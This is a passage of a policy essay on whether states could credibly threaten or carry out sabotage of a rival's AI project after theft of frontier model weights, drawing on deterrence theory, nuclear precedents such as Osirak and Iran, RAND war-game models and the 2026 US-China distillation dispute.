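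Scattering the chips is quicker, and it protects them by giving the attacker more targets. If the thief divided its 40,000 chips equally among 40 sites, an attacker would have to find and destroy 36 of them to remove 90 percent of the chips. Each site would draw a little over 1 megawatt and could occupy part of an ordinary commercial building. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) considers data centres that serve military AI to be plausible targets, and recalls the lists of airfields and missile silos that Cold War planners kept. A similar list of small sites in rented commercial space would be much harder to keep up to date.

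Scattering chips across sites slows a developer's training run. Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, and they spend much of their time waiting if they are far apart. According to KultureGeek's *Les Émirats vont disperser et fortifier leur mégaprojet de data centers IA*, the dispersed sites in the Emirati plan would need more high-speed links and could be harder to use as a single supercomputer.

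Researchers are reducing how much separate groups of chips need to communicate during training. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let eight groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps at a time before combining their results. The groups communicated about 500 times less than in normal training, and the model was just as good. The model was small, however, and the method may lose more quality or efficiency on the largest models.

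The thief can run separate copies of a finished model in separate cities, with the copies exchanging only text and code, which take up very little space. To train a new frontier model, the thief would want its chips together in a large building, which satellites can see. If it only wanted to use the stolen model and adapt it occasionally, it could leave the chips scattered.

Spreading the chips across forty sites would make them harder to bomb, but it would also make the project harder to run and easier to spy on. Forty sites need more technicians, guards and spare parts than one, and a failed server might stay down for days until someone who can fix it arrives. Each site also needs its own copy of the weights and its own connection to the rest of the project, which gives hackers and disloyal employees more places to get in.

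## Would a threat of sabotage be believed?

Threatening sabotage might still deter a theft, even if the sabotage would take months to prepare and the thief could partly undo it. But the thief would have to believe the threat before stealing the weights.

A government could draw its red line at theft and threaten to sabotage the AI project of any state that steals its model weights. Or it could tolerate the theft but threaten sabotage if the thief uses the weights to build something dangerous, say by automating AI research or designing a biological weapon.

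MIRI lists seven conditions that a deterrent threat has to meet, drawing on a study of deterrence by Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND:

1. The target can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can tell when someone crosses the line.
3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The target believes that the state is able to carry out the threat.
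5. The target believes that the state is willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the target would gain.
7. The target considers costs and benefits when it decides.

MIRI applied these conditions to a bid for superintelligence and found MAIM weak on most of them, especially its red lines. The assessment differs on some conditions when the threat is a response to stolen model weights.

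### Where the line is and who can see it

The line against theft is easier to explain because copying a file is a single act, whereas nobody can say exactly when a company's AI research becomes a bid for dominance. MIRI and Wildeford both worry about salami slicing, in which a state approaches superintelligence in small steps, none serious enough to justify an attack. A thief has fewer such steps, but it could take last year's model, or the training code without the weights, and wait to see what happens. An opponent who knows exactly where the line is can safely come right up to it, a drawback of precise threats that Karl Mueller of RAND describes in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

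A rival can also get much of what it wants without stealing anything. A ban on theft is enough if the victim only wants to keep the weights to itself, but it doesn't fully protect the victim's lead in AI. The rival could still narrow that lead through distillation, hiring the developer's engineers or its own research.

A ban on dangerous use is closer to what the victim fears but much harder to word. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives the example of forbidding states to train a model that reaches some advanced level of hacking ability. A stolen model may already have that ability, and using it would not break the ban because the thief did not train it. The ban would have to name a use instead, such as running thousands of copies to do AI research without human researchers. Even then, the thief could distil the stolen model into a new one and claim that it was no longer using stolen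 weights.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of NATO, which doesn't announce exactly when it would shoot down a Russian jet or drone. Russia would probably be bolder if it expected no response at all.

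A vague ban on dangerous use might therefore have some effect. But a blackout or a jet in foreign airspace is obvious to everyone, so the main uncertainty is how the other side will respond. Someone who steals model weights can also hope that the victim will never find out.

A thief can reasonably hope to avoid an attack, because the victim may discover the theft months later or not at all. Suppose the thief sees a 30 percent chance that the victim will discover the theft and identify the culprit, and a 50 percent chance that the victim will then attack. The thief sees only a 15 percent chance of an attack overall, however firmly the victim words its threat. The victim can at least look for evidence in the developer's own systems, without access to anything abroad.

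To enforce a ban on dangerous use, the victim would have to know what the thief was doing inside its data centres. Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to a rival's progress, because progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and data. He cites the surprise in Washington at DeepSeek's R1 model. In one of his examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and prepares to sabotage the project. In another, the United States misses a real breakthrough. A victim of theft knows what the stolen model can do, but not whether the thief is using the copies to serve customers or to do research.

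The victim may also have little time to respond. MIRI considers it plausible that fully automated AI research would move too fast for a rival to notice and react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between the start of an intelligence recursion and superintelligence. Theft would still give the victim less warning before the recursion starts.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose winning them by threatening sabotage. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat isn't effective until the state can monitor its red line, which requires inspections. The state could instead threaten assets unrelated to AI, but MIRI considers this unprecedented and expects states to resist such blackmail. MIRI would prefer red lines around things outsiders can see, such as large concentrations of chips. A victim of theft that drew such a line would also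 be forbidding much of the thief's legitimate AI work.

Without inspections, the victim would depend on spies to learn how the thief was using the copy. Arnold notes that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets. Agents who broke into the thief's laboratory could also take the thief's own weights, and the thief could then accuse the victim of the same offence.

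Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Mueller warn that threatening attacks based on such poor information could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia and may misread what it sees. Mazarr repeats the warning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM's proposals for communication and inspections would reduce the danger. Their answer supports inspections better than it supports threats, because without inspections, a government that has publicly promised to attack is under more pressure to act on a doubtful report than one that has promised nothing.

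### Threats made after the theft

Demanding that a thief delete stolen model weights is compellence, which is usually harder than deterrence. The thief has to give up something it already has and in effect admit to the theft, whereas a state complying with a deterrent threat only has to do nothing and can claim it never planned to act. The victim also has to set a deadline and decide what to do if the thief ignores it, while a state making a deterrent threat can wait.

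Even powerful states succeed in forcing others to comply only about a third of the time, according to Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, which summarises a book by the political scientist Reid Pauly. The figure is only a rough guide to how a threat of sabotage would fare after a theft of model weights, because it doesn't come from disputes over AI.

A ban on dangerous use has an advantage here because it is still a form of deterrence after the theft. A thief that has not yet used the copy to automate AI research can comply quietly by not starting. The victim must then choose between demanding deletion, which would mean reversing the theft, and forbidding dangerous use, which it can hardly monitor.

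Demanding that the thief delete the stolen copy as well as avoid dangerous uses of it could weaken the second demand. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly warns that compellence can undermine deterrence, and he wants military signals towards North Korea to support deterrence rather than denuclearization. Similarly, a thief that won't delete the copy and expects to be attacked for keeping it gains nothing by limiting how it uses the copy in the meantime, and may even use it sooner.

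### Ability and will

The thief also has to believe that the victim can carry out the threat. A government can display its missiles, but if it showed the thief a way into the thief's data centres, the thief would close it. Its cyber threats therefore depend heavily on its reputation. As for missiles, Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

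In two tabletop exercises that MIRI mentions, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players commonly had the United States and China secretly sabotage each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both projects but did not stop them. When the essay was written, its author had not seen a scenario in which any sabotage, even missile strikes, halted AI development. He concedes that the sample is limited, and a game's result depends on its rules. But the pattern is consistent with the limits of real cyber and physical attacks.

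The bigger problem is probably whether the victim would be willing to carry out the sabotage, because the thief may be able to deter it. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 nuclear policy review, in which the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China would have to consider that before sabotaging an American AI project, and it might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A victim of theft usually has less at stake than China would in that situation, because it still has the model and probably a better one on the way. A nuclear-armed thief could make the victim hesitate by making a similar declaration.

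Leaders are more likely to carry out a threat if their allies and their own public would regard the attack as legitimate. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call threats to sabotage superintelligence projects unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the aggressor is the state that bids for total dominance. Self-defence is harder to claim after a theft, because states have always spied on each other and copying a file leaves the developer's project intact.

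Wildeford points out that most people see AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, just as nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930 but later became accepted policy. A thief deciding what to do before that change would still have reason to doubt a threat of sabotage.

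Governments can try to make a threat more believable. Mueller mentions making a public commitment that would be politically damaging to abandon. But leaders prefer to stay free to change course, and he notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats over the past decade. Delaney says something similar about China's many "final warnings". A small first attack might show that a government is serious, but it would also warn the thief to improve its defences.

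Mueller adds that some threats need no such support, because carrying them out would be in the state's interest. A thief could therefore ignore the victim's speeches and consider whether an attack would be worth the risk to the victim.

### When an attack would be worth the risk

A simple rule compares what the victim can expect to gain and lose. Let s be the chance that the attack succeeds, D the value of the delay it would cause, p the chance that it leads to a wider war, and L the cost of that war. The attack pays on average only if

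sD > pL

or, put differently, if p is below sD/L. Suppose that the attack has an even chance of success and that a war would cost 100 times as much as the delay is worth. Then p must be below 0.5 percent. Leaders would have to believe that fewer than one such attack in 200 would lead to a wider war.

These numbers and those that follow are illustrative because nobody knows the real values. The rule also leaves out smaller losses, such as the resources and secret access the operation uses up. If those added up to a fifth of D, the limit would fall to 0.3 percent.

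The limit rises sharply if leaders believe the stolen model would give the thief a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose they consider domination by the thief as bad as the war, and think a successful attack would lower the chance of domination by 10 percentage points. D is then a tenth of L, and the attack is worthwhile if p is below 5 percent. If they are sure that a successful attack would prevent domination and that nothing else would, D equals L, and they would accept any risk of war below 50 percent.

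Leaders' beliefs about AI could therefore affect their willingness to attack more than any public commitment. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, sets out the variables that shape such decisions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses their work in *Import AI 430* (2025) and concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because leaders need to understand what AI might do, but understanding it could make them readier to attack.

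The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI is unlikely to make a nuclear-armed country defenceless. An attacker could not be confident of destroying a well-protected nuclear arsenal, partly because it could never test the plan under real conditions. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered by a smuggler or an underwater drone. If Fearon is right, the benefit of a delay is much smaller than the harm of a war, and the strict limit of 0.5 percent may be closer to the truth than the others.

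Leaders might still act on an exaggerated fear, as Mueller emphasises, but Mazarr saw little sign of such fear when he wrote. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead, and Chinese experts mostly saw the competition as gradual. A thief who also saw little fear would have good reason to doubt a threat of missile strikes.

The thief can also make an attack look riskier. Wildeford describes a strategy in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, strengthen its data centres and conceal its AI project's progress. A nuclear-armed thief could do the same. The victim would then expect a higher chance of war and a lower chance of success.

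A victim that leads in AI also has more infrastructure exposed to retaliatory sabotage. Mueller compares this to a chess player who gladly trades a rook for the opponent's queen. A state losing the AI race might accept damage to its own project if it could do more damage to the leader's. Suppose there is an even chance that the thief retaliates against the victim's data centres, causing a loss equal to D, the value of the delay. The expected loss is then half of D, which cancels the expected gain even if there is no risk of war. However, Mueller thinks the American AI industry is too large and diverse to cripple easily, so the real loss might be smaller.

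### What the thief stands to gain

Even a believable threat fails if the thief still expects to gain from stealing. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Rehman and his colleagues that a state has little reason to halt its AI project to avoid sabotage, because it would lose the project either way. Likewise, a thief has little reason to hold back if the victim threatens only to disable the copy, because the thief would have no copy either way. Suppose the copy is worth $100 million to the thief, stealing it costs $5 million, and the victim has a 90 percent chance of disabling it immediately. The thief still gains $5 million on average. Mueller makes the general point that deterrence by denial depends on the attacker having a lot to lose by trying, because otherwise even a tiny chance of success may be worth taking.

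To change this, the victim could threaten something the thief had before the theft, such as its other data centres. This is deterrence by punishment, and an unlikely punishment has to be severe. At the 15 percent chance of attack in the earlier example, the thief has an 85 percent chance of keeping a copy worth 100. To outweigh that, the thief would have to lose about 570 in an attack, nearly six times what the copy is worth. MIRI warns that moving from denial to punishment makes uncontrolled escalation more likely.

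The thief may also value theft for more than the single model it gains. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the United States reach advanced AI first and then make better use of the results. Spying on American AI research would be a priority under that strategy, and giving it up would mean changing the whole plan.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats can be useful even if they don't stop a project. If a state reserves its worst threats for an intelligence recursion, a rival may choose less risky methods, and it will have to spend money on defences even if no attack comes. This is a good argument for the ban on dangerous use. A thief that complies can still use the copy to write software or analyse intelligence, so the threat only has to outweigh the extra gain from the forbidden activity.

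That extra gain could still be enormous if the thief believes automated research would bring it dominance. A threat might then make the thief work faster. Mazarr and his colleagues point out that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals attack could use the technology to prevent the attack.

MIRI's last condition is that the target weighs costs and benefits. Most governments do, and they often avoid large risks even when the average outcome looks favourable. MIRI thinks this might deter a state from making a massive investment that sabotage would probably ruin, but theft requires a much smaller investment. Desperate leaders may also take risks they would normally avoid. Mueller gives the example of Japan's decision to launch a disastrous war in 1941, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race would feel similarly desperate. An agency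 or company might also steal weights without a decision by national leaders, and a threat aimed at those leaders would not prevent that.

### Why a threat needs a promise

A thief has a reason to comply only if it expects to be better off by complying. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that even severe and believable threats can fail if the target doesn't trust the other side to hold back after the target complies. The conclusion of his book, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, describes an assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a state's threats more convincing also make its promise of restraint less convincing.

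Sabotage would make this dilemma especially difficult. A thief that found the victim's hackers already inside its data centres might believe the threat, but would have little reason to think they would leave after it deleted the copy. The victim is also a competitor, and would benefit from slowing the thief's project whether or not the thief complied. And since nobody can prove that the last copy is gone, the thief might delete everything and still suffer an attack.

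The promise is easier to believe if the thief can check whether the victim is keeping it. Mueller says rewards tend to work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well. The victim could, for instance, sell the thief's country chips or access to its models, and stop if it discovered another theft. Pauly considers the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme an example of assurance working.

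However, rewarding restraint creates a conflict between the two red lines. If the victim promises to leave the copy alone as long as the thief doesn't use it dangerously, other states will learn that they can steal weights and keep them. A government could reduce this problem by threatening sanctions and expulsions for the theft itself and reserving sabotage for dangerous use. Threats of sanctions and expulsions are easier to believe because they carry less risk of war. The thief would then be punished for stealing but would still have a reason not to use the copy dangerously.

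## What have governments done in comparable cases?

No government has publicly confirmed that a state stole frontier weights, so nobody can study how a victim responded. The closest precedents concern nuclear weapons. Since the 1940s, several governments have had to decide whether to attack a rival before it finished building a bomb.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) counts more than a dozen attacks on such facilities since 1941 and notes that governments considered attacks more often than they carried them out. Many of the attacks came during wars already under way. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant that Germany was using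 in occupied Norway, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 are the best-known exceptions.

Fuhrmann and Kreps studied what made states more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a country building the bomb. The risk was higher if the two countries had fought before, if their foreign policy interests diverged, or if the country building the bomb was highly autocratic. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept serious consequences if they see a particular country's bomb as a major threat to their security.

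The study covers attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, which could retaliate only by conventional means. Its finding about retaliation is therefore a poor guide to how a victim would respond to a theft by China or Russia. It applies better to a thief without nuclear weapons, but only if the victim feels as threatened by a stolen AI model as Israel felt by the prospect of an Iraqi bomb.

### The decision not to bomb China

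By the study's measures, China was a likely target in the early 1960s. It had fought the United States in Korea, was highly autocratic, and disagreed with the United States about almost everything. Using declassified documents, William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson found that American officials considered options for attacking China's nuclear programme, including air strikes, secret sabotage, and raids by commandos from Taiwan.

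President Kennedy took the danger of a Chinese bomb very seriously. In July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. The following year a State Department study concluded that bombing would at best put the plants out of operation for a few years, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. President Johnson's senior advisers agreed in September 1964 that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one a month later.

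The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1969, after its troops had fought Chinese troops on their shared border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not carry out the strike, although China's arsenal was tiny compared with its own.

These decisions are probably the best nuclear precedents for a theft by a major power. Both superpowers were far stronger than China, and both had leaders who feared what China would do with the bomb. China is much stronger now, so bombing it would be more dangerous. But leaders in the 1960s could not damage a plant through its computers, as Stuxnet later did in Iran. A president who rejected missile strikes today could still choose a cyber operation.

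### What the attacks achieved

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Israel claimed the raid had set back Iraq's nuclear ambitions by at least a decade, according to the University of Southern California's Dornsife college. Many Western officials came to agree. Dick Cheney, defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making that war easier.

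Several scholars think the raid on Osirak hastened Iraq's nuclear weapons programme rather than delaying it. A summary of research from Harvard's Belfer Center describes evidence that Iraq had not intended to make plutonium for weapons in the reactor, but wanted to gain know-how that it could use later in a more suitable one. According to the summary, the raid led Iraq to pursue the bomb with far more focus and determination, and it was close to succeeding when the Gulf War interrupted the effort. Richard Betts's *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006) finds no evidence that the raid caused any delay. A 2004 policy brief quoted on the political science blog Duck of Minerva also concludes that the raid may have hastened the programme.

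Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the programme grew from 400 staff to 7,000 after Israel bombed the reactor. He was not a reliable witness, so the numbers deserve little weight. No one can know how hard Iraq would have tried without the raid. The raid forced Iraq to make its bomb material by a slower and more difficult route, so it could have delayed Iraq even while it made Saddam Hussein more determined.

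A thief's government might react to sabotage in the same way. If the stolen copy was one project among many at a commercial laboratory, the government might respond to an attack by taking over the laboratory, giving it most of the country's chips and continuing the work in secret. The parallel is weaker if the thief is already doing everything it can, because an attack can't make it much more determined.

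Estimates of how long the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025 delayed Iran's nuclear program varied widely. President Trump said that American forces had obliterated the main enrichment sites. A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. The director of the CIA said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon settled on an estimate of one to two years. Israel's atomic energy commission estimated many years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

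Some of these people had reasons to exaggerate the damage, but they were also measuring different things. A country can restart a few centrifuges long before it rebuilds an industry. Similarly, after an attack on its data centres, a thief might be able to run the stolen copy on a few servers within days, but it would take longer to regain the compute for automated research.

Iran also had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors lost track of this stockpile after the strikes. Like stolen model weights, the stockpile is small, easy to move and the product of years of work. Stolen weights are even harder to deal with because the thief can copy them.

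The United States and Israel began a second air campaign against Iran in February 2026, eight months after the first. The second war may have had other aims too, but the first had not ended the conflict over Iran's nuclear programme. A victim of model theft might likewise find that one attack on the rival's project is not enough.

### When a rival stole the design

Attackers targeted Osirak and the Iranian sites to stop nuclear programmes, regardless of who had designed the equipment. Two other nuclear cases began with theft.

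The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied it. Fuchs confessed in January 1950. The United States still had far more nuclear weapons, and a few American officials favoured a preventive war. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested one in an August 1950 speech, the Truman administration disowned it. Britain imprisoned Fuchs, American prosecutors pursued other members of the spy ring, and Truman pressed ahead with the more powerful hydrogen bomb.

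In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands, copied European centrifuge designs and took them home. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. The countries that considered force were those that feared a Pakistani bomb. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the early 1980s but didn't. In 1981 bombers targeted suppliers to Pakistan's nuclear programme in Switzerland and West Germany. Israel was suspected, but nobody proved it was responsible.

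A stolen AI model could also alarm a third country more than the victim. If China stole an American model, Taiwan or India might feel more threatened than the United States would. Neither would have the original model to test, and they might learn of the theft only if the United States told them.

The Soviet Union and Pakistan both got the bomb even though other states had years to interfere. Each had to build factories and produce nuclear material before it could turn stolen designs into a weapon. A thief with suitable chips can use stolen model weights within days, which leaves other states far less time to interfere.

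### When an AI race might tempt leaders to attack

Burdette and Demelash apply the theory of preventive war to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The theory starts from the idea that nobody can hold a country to a promise of restraint once it has become much stronger, a problem that MAIM also raises.

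Suppose two countries disagree over something worth 100, and one has stolen the other's AI model. The victim has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 15 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting now is therefore worth 55 to the victim (70 − 15). If the victim waits, the stolen model lowers its chance of winning to 60 percent, and a war is then worth only 45. But the two countries could make a deal at that point and avoid losing a combined 30. If they split that 30 evenly, the victim ends up with 60, so waiting is better than fighting now.

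If its chance of winning would instead fall to 50 percent, the deal is worth only 50, and the victim does better by fighting now. In this example, the victim should wait unless its chance would fall by more than 15 percentage points. That limit would be 30 points if a war cost twice as much, and nuclear weapons raise it much further.

Clark passes on the four variables that Burdette and Demelash consider most important:

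1. What kind of change in relative power leaders expect.
2. How well an attack, or some other way of holding the rival back, would work.
3. What each of these options would cost.
4. Whether leaders think a clash is coming anyway, either as a war or as bullying by a rival that has grown stronger.

An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. Clark adds that the danger is smaller if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a trailing country would think it had time to catch up.

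*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, another RAND paper, which an Argentine defence university presents under this Spanish title, adds that uncertainty about AGI could make leaders fear the worst. It could instead discourage them from taking a great risk when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of Burdette and Demelash's study, examines three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It considers countries more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One possible reason is that a country that has AGI already knows what the technology can do, while a country trying to stop a rival from building it has to act on a prediction.

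For most thefts, the four variables favour restraint. The shift in power is sudden but usually temporary, because the stolen model becomes outdated. Sabotage can't reliably disable every copy. Attacking a nuclear-armed thief could be extremely dangerous. And a theft is weak evidence about whether conflict is inevitable, since even friendly governments spy on each other, although it may convince leaders who already expected the worst.

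The theft of a model that could automate AI research would be different, because the victim would have had a monopoly on it until the theft. That is close to the situation Burdette and Demelash consider more dangerous. But the thief would already have the model, so the victim would have to restore its monopoly rather than preserve it, which is harder.

Burdette and Demelash suggest reducing the temptation to attack by investing in dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. This conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Following the advice would make a thief safer from sabotage and a victim safer from retaliation.

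### Exercises, models and scenarios

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised an imaginary American president. They first learned that China had launched a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached what it considered AGI and asked for government support.

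Participants often recommended investing more in AI and relaxing energy regulations. They disagreed more about how to treat China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures, while those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Participants also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims quickly, because their advice depended on whether those claims were true.

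The exercise did not involve a theft, but a president would face similar questions after one. An adviser who believed the stolen model would soon give China a permanent advantage would probably recommend stronger action than one who expected it to be obsolete in a year. Real leaders might be more cautious than the participants, who risked nothing by being bold.

In the tabletop games that MIRI describes, by contrast, the United States and China often sabotaged each other. A simple mathematical model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives the same result. It treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if they cooperated, but each does better by turning on the other.

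For example, suppose each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other's project and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each country gains 1 by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it and end up with 2 instead of 3. The RAND paper finds that adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps rivals cooperate by letting them punish each other later.

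The outcome depends on how much sabotage harms the country that commits it. If the risk of war lowered the saboteur's result by 2 in the example above, each country would do better to leave the other alone. MIRI asks why we don't already see states using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, apart from export controls. Harm to the saboteur might be part of the reason. Leaders may also not yet believe that AI is dangerous enough, or the sabotage may be secret.

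The scenario closest to a theft of weights is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, a model that a fictional American company is using to speed up its own research, in February 2027. The company notices and tells the White House, and the president retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on China's leading AI developer. But China has moved much of its compute to a heavily guarded site and disconnected it from outside networks, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, and the Chinese developer hurries to start using the stolen model.

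In this story, the theft doesn't win China the race. The American company soon builds better models, and by autumn its Chinese competitor is about two months behind. The retaliation achieves little because it begins after the theft, when the target has already prepared for it.

The failed attacks in the *AI 2027* scenario are an informed guess about how well China could defend itself, and another team could just as easily have written a success. The similar result in MIRI's tabletop games, where sabotage slowed AI projects without stopping them, is weaker support than it seems, because one of those games was based on *AI 2027* and probably shares many of its assumptions.

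### The response to Chinese distillation in 2026

The American government has responded to what it calls the theft of AI models, although its accusations concern distillation, not stolen weights. On 21 July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of building a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable while evading detection.

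Fedasiuk describes Washington as divided over what to do. Some wanted to restrict Chinese models or ban them from American infrastructure. Others, including engineers who rely on those models, warned that this would be expensive and denied that anything improper had happened. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than their American competitors.

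Fedasiuk wants the government to punish laboratories for large-scale fraud, not for distillation itself. He argues that a ban on distillation could not be enforced because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He thinks the government already has the legal powers to impose sanctions for fraud.

AI companies could act without waiting for the government. Anthropic had banned accounts, and the leading American companies had agreed earlier in the year to work together against distillation. According to Tom's Hardware, some foreign developers got around such measures by buying records of other people's conversations with American models, held through legitimate accounts. The US cyber security agency CISA advised companies on how to detect and prevent distillation. By September, some efforts towards sanctions had been made in Congress, but there was no official proposal.

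China rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI. Later that month the two governments agreed to hold talks about advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The accusations continued, including from the House Homeland Security Committee in November. By early December there was also public concern about whether American companies could protect their weights.

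These publicly reported measures are accusations, threats of sanctions, account bans and technical advice. None is sabotage, but this is only weak evidence that no sabotage took place, because covert sabotage is meant to go unnoticed.

The response to stolen weights may also differ from the response to distillation. Distillation is easier to tolerate, because the rival gets only an imitation and the developer can hinder it by closing accounts. The theft of a frontier model would therefore put more pressure on a president to act. However, some reasons for restraint would remain. American companies would still want to sell to China and use its cheaper models. Beijing threatened countermeasures over sanctions, and it would have a stronger reason to respond to an attack on its data centres.

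## How could sabotage escalate?

A conflict over stolen weights could escalate deliberately or through misunderstanding. A government that stole the weights and then lost a data centre to sabotage might choose to retaliate with a larger attack. It might also mistake a limited attack for the start of a war.

### Retaliation, spillover and shared data centres

The most likely reply to sabotage is more sabotage. Between late 2011 and 2013, after Stuxnet had damaged Iran's centrifuges, Iranian hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. US prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks on 46 financial institutions. In August 2012 a cyberattack wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran. Iran was also angry about sanctions, so nobody knows how much of this was revenge for Stuxnet. But Iran chose targets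 it could reach, including one in a third country, rather than an American enrichment plant.

If a government disables a thief's data centre, the thief could respond by attacking banks, ports or power companies as well as data centres, perhaps using the stolen model to find their weaknesses. The government would regard this as a new attack, but the thief, especially one that denied the theft, would say it was retaliating for the sabotage.

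Damage can also spread further than the attacker intended. In June 2017 Russian military hackers slipped destructive malware, NotPetya, into an update for a Ukrainian tax program. It spread around the world within hours, crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. Stuxnet reached roughly 100,000 computers but did little harm outside Natanz, because its designers made it act only on a particular arrangement of equipment. A victim of theft could take similar care, but that takes time, during which the stolen model becomes more outdated.

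Even precise sabotage can hurt bystanders if they depend on the same equipment as the target. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled satellite modems that Ukrainian forces used. The attack also cut the remote link to about 5,800 wind turbines, mostly in Germany.

Commercial data centres also mix military and civilian customers. The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a contract worth up to $9 billion, and the same companies serve hospitals and banks. If a thief ran the stolen copy in a similar cloud, one outage could delay surgery, freeze payments and cut off a military headquarters from its computer systems. Delaney warns that an attack on AI infrastructure could look more hostile than the attacker intended, because so much economic and military power depends on that infrastructure. Officers at the headquarters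 would know that their systems had failed, but not that the attacker was targeting the stolen model.

### Attacks that look like something worse

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, two teenagers in California, advised by a young Israeli, broke into American military computers. Officials at first suspected Iraq.

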